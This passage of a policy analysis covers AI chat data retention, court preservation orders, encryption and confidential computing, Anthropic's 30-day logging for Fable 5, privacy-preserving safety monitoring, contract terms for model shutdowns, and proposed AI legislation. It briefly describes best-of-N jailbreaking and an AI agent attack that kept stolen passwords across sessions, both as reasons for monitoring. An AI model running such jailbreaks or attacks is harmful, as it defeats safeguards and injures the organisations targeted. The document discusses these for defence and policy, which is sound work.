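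Even for these customers, what is retained depends on which features they use. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, uploaded files and saved conversations stay on its servers until the customer deletes them, whatever the retention setting, and an encrypted cache can last up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic also keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and its zero-retention agreements normally don't cover Claude for Work.

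Under short automatic deletion, a company stores chats for a fixed time and then erases them. If it deletes a chat after 30 days, it can truthfully respond to a subpoena on day 31 that it no longer has the chat. But OpenAI and Anthropic apply their 30-day limits for consumers mainly to chats that users delete, and keep the rest. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might have avoided the privacy dispute with the news publishers by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. If OpenAI had always erased every chat after 90 days, chats from before about October 2023 would have been gone when the Times sued that December, and the publishers' sample of 20 million chats would have lost its first ten months. But users would also have lost their old chats, and many want ChatGPT to remember past conversations.

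A company can also store data that only the user can unlock. By default, Apple encrypts iCloud backups but holds the keys, so it can open a backup when police bring a warrant. With its optional Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data exist only on the user's devices, and Apple cannot read the backup even if a court orders it to. But Apple also cannot help users who lose their devices and recovery key.

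A chatbot company could encrypt saved chats this way, but the model still has to read a prompt to answer it. The company could instead run the model on the user's phone or computer, so that the prompt never leaves the device. However, the largest models do not fit on a phone, and a developer that sells access to a secret model will not want to hand out copies. Police can still search the device, as the FBI did when it seized Heppner's Claude documents at his home.

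The other solution is sealed hardware, also called confidential computing. The processor encrypts its memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed record of the software the server is running, a step called remote attestation, and connects only if that software is an approved version. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such systems give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A government could order the operator to install an update that copies prompts, so users are safe only if someone independent checks each version.

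Finally, a company can store data separately by region or type of customer. OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose where it stores their content, at a 10% surcharge for newer models. In most regions, it may still process the content elsewhere, and account details can leave any region. Separation makes it easier to exempt a group of users from an order, but a US court can still reach their data, because its power depends on whether OpenAI controls the data.

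### One deleted chat under the May 2025 order

Suppose on 1 June 2025, while Judge Wang's preservation order was in force, a ChatGPT Plus user in Ohio deleted a chat about a dispute with an employer. The table compares what happened to such chats with what would probably have happened if OpenAI had adopted each design before the lawsuit.

| Design | Would OpenAI have kept the chat? | Could OpenAI have read it? | Could OpenAI have produced it for the publishers? |
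|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion within 30 days, as promised | Yes | Yes, though only a small legal and security team had access | Yes, if a court ordered it |
| Deletion within one day | Yes, because the order was already in force | Yes | Yes |
| Zero data retention | No | No | No |
| Saved chats encrypted with the user's key | Yes, in scrambled form | No | Only the scrambled copy |
| Model running on the user's device | No | No | No; the publishers would have had to ask the user |
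| Sealed hardware that saves nothing | No | No | No |
| Storage in another region | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise account | No, as the order did not cover it | Possibly, until deletion within 30 days | Not after deletion |

If someone had deleted the chat on 10 May, three days before Wang's order, a one-day deletion schedule would have erased it in time, but under the 30-day schedule it would still have been on OpenAI's servers. With user-held keys, the app could also destroy the key when the user deletes a chat, leaving an encrypted copy that nobody can open.

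The table assumes that the court would not have ordered OpenAI to start recording chats, and Wang gave no such order. But even with zero data retention, a prompt passes through OpenAI's servers in readable form, so a litigant might persuade a judge that the company could save it. Sealed hardware and on-device models are safer against such an order, because OpenAI would have to redesign the service to comply.

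### Why the timing matters

A developer must adopt these designs before it comes under a litigation hold, which can begin before anyone sues. If OpenAI had moved every ChatGPT user to zero data retention in January 2024, a week after the Times sued, the publishers could have accused it of destroying evidence on a far larger scale than they do now.

Companies already in court over what their models write may no longer be able to change some existing products on their own. They can still ask the other side or the judge to accept a narrower arrangement, such as keeping a sample of chats and deleting the rest. A new product that has never kept logs is easier to defend, particularly if the company can show that it chose the design for its customers' sake before any dispute arose.

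### The British order over Apple's encrypted backups

A government can also order a company to change its design. In January 2025 the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice required access to encrypted iCloud backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the notice appears to rest on section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and that companies are not allowed to reveal such notices.

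Apple had promised never to build a "backdoor or master key", and it kept that promise in the UK by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection. In February 2025 it stopped offering the feature to new users there and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that the withdrawal appears to have satisfied the notice, since Apple holds the keys to ordinary UK backups.

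The UK reportedly withdrew the first notice and later issued a second that covered only British users. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is also challenging the notices, says Apple's first case was dismissed in October 2025 and Apple has since brought another. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

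The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties aim to have that question heard in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the act may not allow the government to regulate a company's privacy features, and that the notice interferes with users' rights more than necessary. The government replies that such decisions belong with elected ministers and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". As of 21 November, new UK users still could not turn the feature on, while users elsewhere could.

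The encryption did make it harder for the government to act secretly. With an ordinary backup, police can serve a warrant and the user may never know. The government needed a change that affected millions of people to reach backups that Apple could not open, and the press reported it within weeks. British users still lost the feature.

### Why Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5

Zero data retention also makes it harder for a developer to notice dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic screens each request as it arrives, but some attacks consist of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which somebody sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Anthropic has to compare requests over time to spot this.

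From 9 June 2026, the company therefore kept all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those of customers with zero-retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the new rule took precedence over those agreements. Customers could keep zero retention on older models. The rule was not an override, because no outside authority had imposed it.

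Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated system flags something, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

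That last exception exposes customers to the kind of order OpenAI received. If a court ordered Anthropic to preserve Fable 5 logs, a law firm's confidential work could stay on Anthropic's servers for as long as the case lasted.

Many businesses refused to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose its secret questions. Anthropic had predicted that its retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

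The safety argument for keeping data is still serious. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack, documented by Anthropic, on roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Connecting those sessions would be difficult for a system that deletes every request immediately. The example supports keeping data for some time, though not 30 days in particular.

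### Monitoring without handing over the logs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since developed ways to look for patterns in conversations without letting their staff read them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets a business store its logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, and sends warnings to the customer's security team.

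The system entered public beta in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that 30-day retention remains the default for Fable 5 and its successors, but that eligible customers can use zero data retention while they move to the new system.

OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. The customer can store the content, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that its staff do not have. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The OpenAI and Anthropic designs have become quite similar, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted them.

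Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs differ in who receives the warning. Anthropic's goes to the customer, which works well if a thief has stolen a bank's password but badly if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic still screens individual requests and offers the system only to eligible organisations, which reduces this risk. OpenAI receives a signal itself and can cut off a customer without seeing what the customer wrote.

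Neither system makes conversations unreadable to software. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, a program has to unlock the data to scan it, so a company's systems may be able to read conversations even if its employees can't. Sealed hardware could help by letting outsiders verify that the scanning program sends out only a warning.

The article also notes that neither company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs that a customer stores. A plaintiff might argue that Anthropic controls the logs because its software can open them. Anthropic would have a good reply if the customer can revoke that access at any time. The customer could still receive its own subpoena, but it would then know about the demand and could object.

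Another compromise is to keep only suspicious conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to do this for particular customers, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Most conversations would then leave no record, but the company could miss an attack made up of requests that each look innocent. None of these business arrangements protects people on personal plans, who were most of those affected by Wang's order.

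### Blocking some users instead of everyone

Deleting data does not help a company comply with an order to cut off access. The June 2026 directive also cut off Americans, but only because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported.

Knowing every account holder's nationality would have solved only part of this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies also reach models through the API, from internal tools and autonomous agents. A request from such a tool identifies the company's account but not the person using the tool. An American firm with developers in Canada would have had to separate those developers' requests from those of its American staff and convince Anthropic that it had.

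Restricting access by organisation is more practical. Anthropic already knew which partners used Mythos 5, so it could restore access for the approved US organisations while everyone else waited. A developer could prepare for another order by asking business customers to certify who uses each account. Companies that had done so could then keep their access while the developer blocked the rest.

Checking hundreds of millions of individuals would reduce privacy far more. An internet address suggests where someone is, but not their citizenship, so users would have to show a document such as a passport or green card. Someone who now asks Claude about an illness under a nickname would have to attach their legal identity to the account. Investigators could probably get that identity with a subpoena, and hackers would have another reason to attack the company. People without the right documents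 could lose access even if they were entitled to it.

A developer could reduce these risks by having an outside service check the user's passport once and report only whether the user qualifies. The developer would never see the passport, and the service would never see the chats. Officials might still insist on records showing whom the developer had admitted and why, as proof of compliance.

Selective controls could also make orders restricting access more common. An American customer and members of Congress challenged the shutdown of Fable 5. If only foreigners had lost access, Commerce would have faced less pressure at home to withdraw the directive, and those users might have waited much longer than 18 days to regain it.

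## Wording, contracts and statutes that help a promise survive

Technical protections do little for people who want to keep their old chats, because the developer has to store them. Once a court order covers those chats, users depend partly on what the company has promised to do next. OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days unless it must keep them "for legal or security reasons", but it does not say what it will do for users when such a reason arises.

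### A deletion promise that covers the court order

A more useful version might read:

> We will delete a chat within 30 days after you delete it. We will keep it longer only if a law, a court order or a duty to preserve evidence requires us to keep that chat. If so, we will propose the narrowest requirement that would serve its purpose, and challenge any that we reasonably believe goes too far. We will tell affected users within seven days, and before we give their chats to anyone, unless the law forbids it or a life is in danger. We will store these chats separately, let only a small legal and security team open them, use them for nothing else and never sell them. We will ask every six months whether we can stop keeping them, and delete them within 30 days after the duty ends.

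The exception has to be as wide as the law. A company might prefer to promise that only a court order will stop it deleting chats, but a litigation hold can begin without an order. With that wording, OpenAI could have faced a choice in December 2023 between breaking its promise and destroying evidence. An exception wider than the law causes a different problem. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff held it against the user that Anthropic had reserved the right to disclose data in disputes even without a subpoena. (The draft leaves out OpenAI's exception for security. A company that needs one should write it separately, with its own time limit.)

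OpenAI fought Judge Wang's preservation order without having promised to. But it proposed a narrower option, comparing two samples, only after she had ordered it to keep everything. A duty to propose the narrowest requirement would have pushed OpenAI to suggest the samples in January 2025, when Wang had just refused the publishers' first request and might have welcomed a compromise. The duty could have mattered more in the music publishers' case, where Anthropic agreed to produce its sample of Claude records without filtering it for relevance. The duty would also cover gag orders, which neither company promises to challenge.

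OpenAI told users about the preservation order roughly three weeks after it took effect. People notified within seven days would have learned about two weeks sooner that deleted chats would stay on OpenAI's servers, and some might have left a medical or legal problem out of their chats. Earlier notice would not have protected chats they had already typed. When the government wants one person's chats, notice is much more useful if it comes before the company responds, as it did for Kim.

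Separate storage would have changed little in 2025, because OpenAI already kept the saved chats apart and let only a small team open them. Character.AI may also have to keep some deleted chats as evidence in the lawsuits against it. The ban on selling such chats would matter if the company holding them went bankrupt. A judge could still approve a sale that included them, but would first need an ombudsman's advice if the ban was in the company's formal privacy policy when it filed for bankruptcy.

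The six-monthly review covers a case that a promise to delete chats "when the order ends" would miss. Wang's order has ended, but OpenAI must still keep the chats it saved, with no end date. If OpenAI had promised regular reviews, it would have had a reason to negotiate an end date, and it would now have to ask the publishers or the judge twice a year whether they still need the chats.

This wording creates duties to users, who could sue over a breach if the company puts the wording in its terms of service. It doesn't bind a court or a litigant who never agreed to it. Developers may resist it because of the risk of lawsuits, since a specific promise is easier to break and a breach is easier to prove.

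### What business customers can ask for

Business customers can negotiate terms that cover losing access to a model as well as exposure of their data. Most contracts did not cover an event like the Fable 5 shutdown. Spencer Fane points out that, at 18 days, it was longer than the short outages usually handled with credits but shorter than the long ones that usually give customers a right to terminate. Clauses that excuse a supplier for events beyond its control usually mention wars and natural disasters, but only sometimes government action.

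The firm recommends remedies that grow with the length of the disruption. The periods in the table are only examples, because the firm does not suggest any. They might suit a company like Legion, which had built Fable 5 into its own product.

| Subject | Possible term | What it would have done in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer promptly reports any pending or threatened government order | Might have warned customers before 12 June |
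| Fees | Charges stop on the first day | Customers would have paid nothing for the 18 days |
| Substitute model | The developer offers another model within three days and helps with the move | Anthropic could have offered its older models, which stayed online |
| Exit | The customer may leave after 14 days and recover prepaid fees | Customers could have left from 26 June, four days before Commerce withdrew the order |
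| Losses | The developer pays if it caused the order by breaking a commitment to the government | Nothing, because Anthropic had not yet made its commitments to Commerce |

The notice term could be the most valuable and the hardest to get. If, as an official told Axios, the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, a customer with this term might have had time to prepare. But a developer may not be free to disclose its talks with the government, and it cannot always tell whether an official is threatening it or only complaining.

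A defence contractor would need a second model from a different developer if the government acted against the whole company behind the first, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Spencer Fane suggests that customers require their suppliers to show that they are ready to switch models. Being ready costs money, because the supplier has to test its product on both models and keep testing as the models change.

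If a contract does not allocate the losses, the customer will probably bear most of them. A large bank may be able to negotiate compensation, but a start-up that accepted standard terms will not. Even the bank could struggle to use a term like the one in the table, because the exact commitments Anthropic made to end the export order remain secret. Without knowing them, a customer could not easily prove that a breach had caused a second shutdown.

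Spencer Fane also raises the possibility that a model stays online but becomes less useful. For example, Anthropic's new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often than the old one did. A contract can state how much interruption counts as a material change in the service.

### How a promise gains legal force

In the United States, deception law can apply to a developer's promise even if no contract does. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that breaking their privacy or confidentiality commitments, including a commitment not to train on customers' data, could be illegal. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the agency must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choice.

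A clear exception makes such a case difficult. A user who has read that OpenAI may keep chats for legal reasons can hardly claim to have expected it to delete them during every lawsuit. But *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* notes that the FTC considers the "net impression" a company gives to an ordinary consumer, not only the small print. An advertisement would be risky if it put "ironclad" commitments in the text and the exception in a footnote, as OpenAI's court filing did.

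The FTC now seems more interested in other AI cases. In a proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, it raises concerns about "ideologically motivated distortions" in chatbots' answers. ICLE objects that the proposal gives companies little practical guidance and threatens protected speech. The FTC and the states can still act on a broken deletion promise, but most of the FTC's privacy cases have settled, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the agency's power goes.

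California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they face fines if they do not follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that it would formalise what many developers already did.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step in a November 2025 brief but found large gaps in it. No one systematically checks whether companies comply, so the state attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law also sets no minimum standard. A developer could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A developer that regrets a stricter commitment can publish a new version of its framework without that commitment. SB 53 therefore would not prevent a retreat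 like Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, provided that the company announced the change.

The group preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required developers to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed that ban and brought the rest closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

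The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it harder for developers to abandon their safety commitments. The code, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories with highly capable models must write and follow a safety framework. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is an accepted way to show compliance. A company that abandons the code must still satisfy the act by other means, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine it if it doesn't.

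OpenAI's October 2025 commitments are unusual because it made them to particular officials in exchange for their not opposing its restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from restructuring its for-profit business, but they agreed not to object on certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit parent can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance. It cannot drop these conditions just by announcing a change, but ordinary users have no direct way to enforce them.

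### What legal force buys against an override

These laws and undertakings make it harder for a company to break its own promise. They may not protect the promise from outside pressure, because a court order can override a contract and federal law can override state law.

This objection is largely right about court orders. Privacy laws did not stop Wang, so a user's right to sue under the terms of service would not have stopped her either. OpenAI could also have answered the user's claim by citing its exception. SB 53 would not have helped keep Fable 5 online, because requiring a developer to hold back dangerous models does not give it a right to supply safe ones.

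A bankruptcy court cannot approve a sale that breaks the company's privacy policy if someone shows that the sale would also break another law. A state that turned a promise not to sell chats into a legal duty could therefore block a sale that the promise alone would only delay. The state would have to draft the law carefully, because 23andMe got around genetic privacy laws by selling a subsidiary.

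Legal duties can also protect a company from informal pressure. If officials privately urged OpenAI to release a model before its safety committee was satisfied, OpenAI could reply that the committee has the power to halt the release and that two attorneys general expect it to keep that power. The officials would need a law or an order to force the release, and OpenAI could challenge either in court. Anthropic had no comparable answer for the Pentagon, because its two military limits came from its own policy. A state law could not easily have given it one, since states have little power over how federal agencies use what they buy.

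There is a real risk that federal law will preempt, or displace, state rules. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House draft from June. OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York requirements into federal law and then displacing the state versions. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal was much more detailed about preemption than about how to measure risks or who would assess them.

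The FTC's proposed statement also suggests that federal law may preempt some state AI rules. ICLE would like a uniform national policy but doubts that the FTC Act provides one. It knows of no state AI law that would force a company to violate the act, and courts have not read the act as displacing state consumer protection law.

Preemption does less harm if Congress replaces the state duty with a federal one. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would do this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, which would fill one of the gaps in SB 53. But developers would answer mainly to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 offline without explaining its standard.

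### Laws that would limit the override itself

A law could let the government stop a dangerous model but require defined grounds, a hearing, a time limit and published reasons. Anthropic had none of these safeguards when Commerce ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute in October, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits" and endangers free expression. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing new models that month.

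The main proposals in Congress concern catastrophic risks, so they would not give users any new protection against a preservation order. The table compares how the proposals would deal with a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Checks on developers | Power to stop a model | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | Broader than in Anthropic's draft, according to critics of the draft | Displaced |
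| Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Text not published; reported to cover biological and nuclear risks | Reportedly a continuing injunction power for Commerce | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence | A federal court decides, after a petition from Commerce | Displaced |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside companies | Covers releases and internal training, through a defined process | Mostly left in place |

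The proposals also differ in whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act would initially cover models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold Commerce could change. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its June policy framework, combined with a test of the company's revenue or research spending. It warned that developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

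### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its draft bill privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The draft sets very narrow grounds for blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

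These rules would very likely have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown. Commerce acted because researchers had used a bypass to find software flaws, which is far from proof of an imminent catastrophe. The draft would probably not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply chain risk but did not suspend a model.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would also protect dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thinks the draft would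 make it harder to get a court order against a model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

The evaluators also drew criticism because they could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for them, so if they were lax, only Congress could fix the problem. Hashim, however, credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

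Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Some of Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development were too new to put into legislative language.

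Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary orders, but its draft would guard against them by making almost every order difficult to issue. A model's developer often cannot tell how close a disaster is, and Commerce would know less. If officials had to prove that the danger was imminent, they could end up waiting until it was too late to act.

Amodei's outline of 30 November is much less restrictive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises it as allowing a qualified agency to stop a model that passes capability thresholds without matching safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent. The agency could block training as well as release, which Parekh calls close to "a license to train". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, but the summary mentions no deadlines or right to a hearing. He would also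 let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and compliance would not protect developers from lawsuits.

It is less clear what Anthropic will accept in an actual bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close...* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company put the Senate draft on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving Commerce a continuing injunction power. It could consistently support a strong power to block models while opposing one that Commerce could use without enough outside control, but the reports do not explain its objection.

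Congress could model an emergency power on the temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue in an emergency without hearing the other side, but which normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law could let the Commerce Department block a model immediately for up to 14 days, on grounds set out in the statute and with a public summary of its reasons. To extend the block, the department would have to persuade a judge, who would hear the developer and weigh the danger of the model against the harm of blocking it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private.

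Under that rule, Commerce could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June. It would have had to defend the order in court by 26 June, when it was already letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Customers would have known from the first day how long the shutdown could last without a judge's approval.

In September, Semafor reported that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing broader AI legislation. President Trump would still have to sign it, and so accept limits on powers his administration has used.
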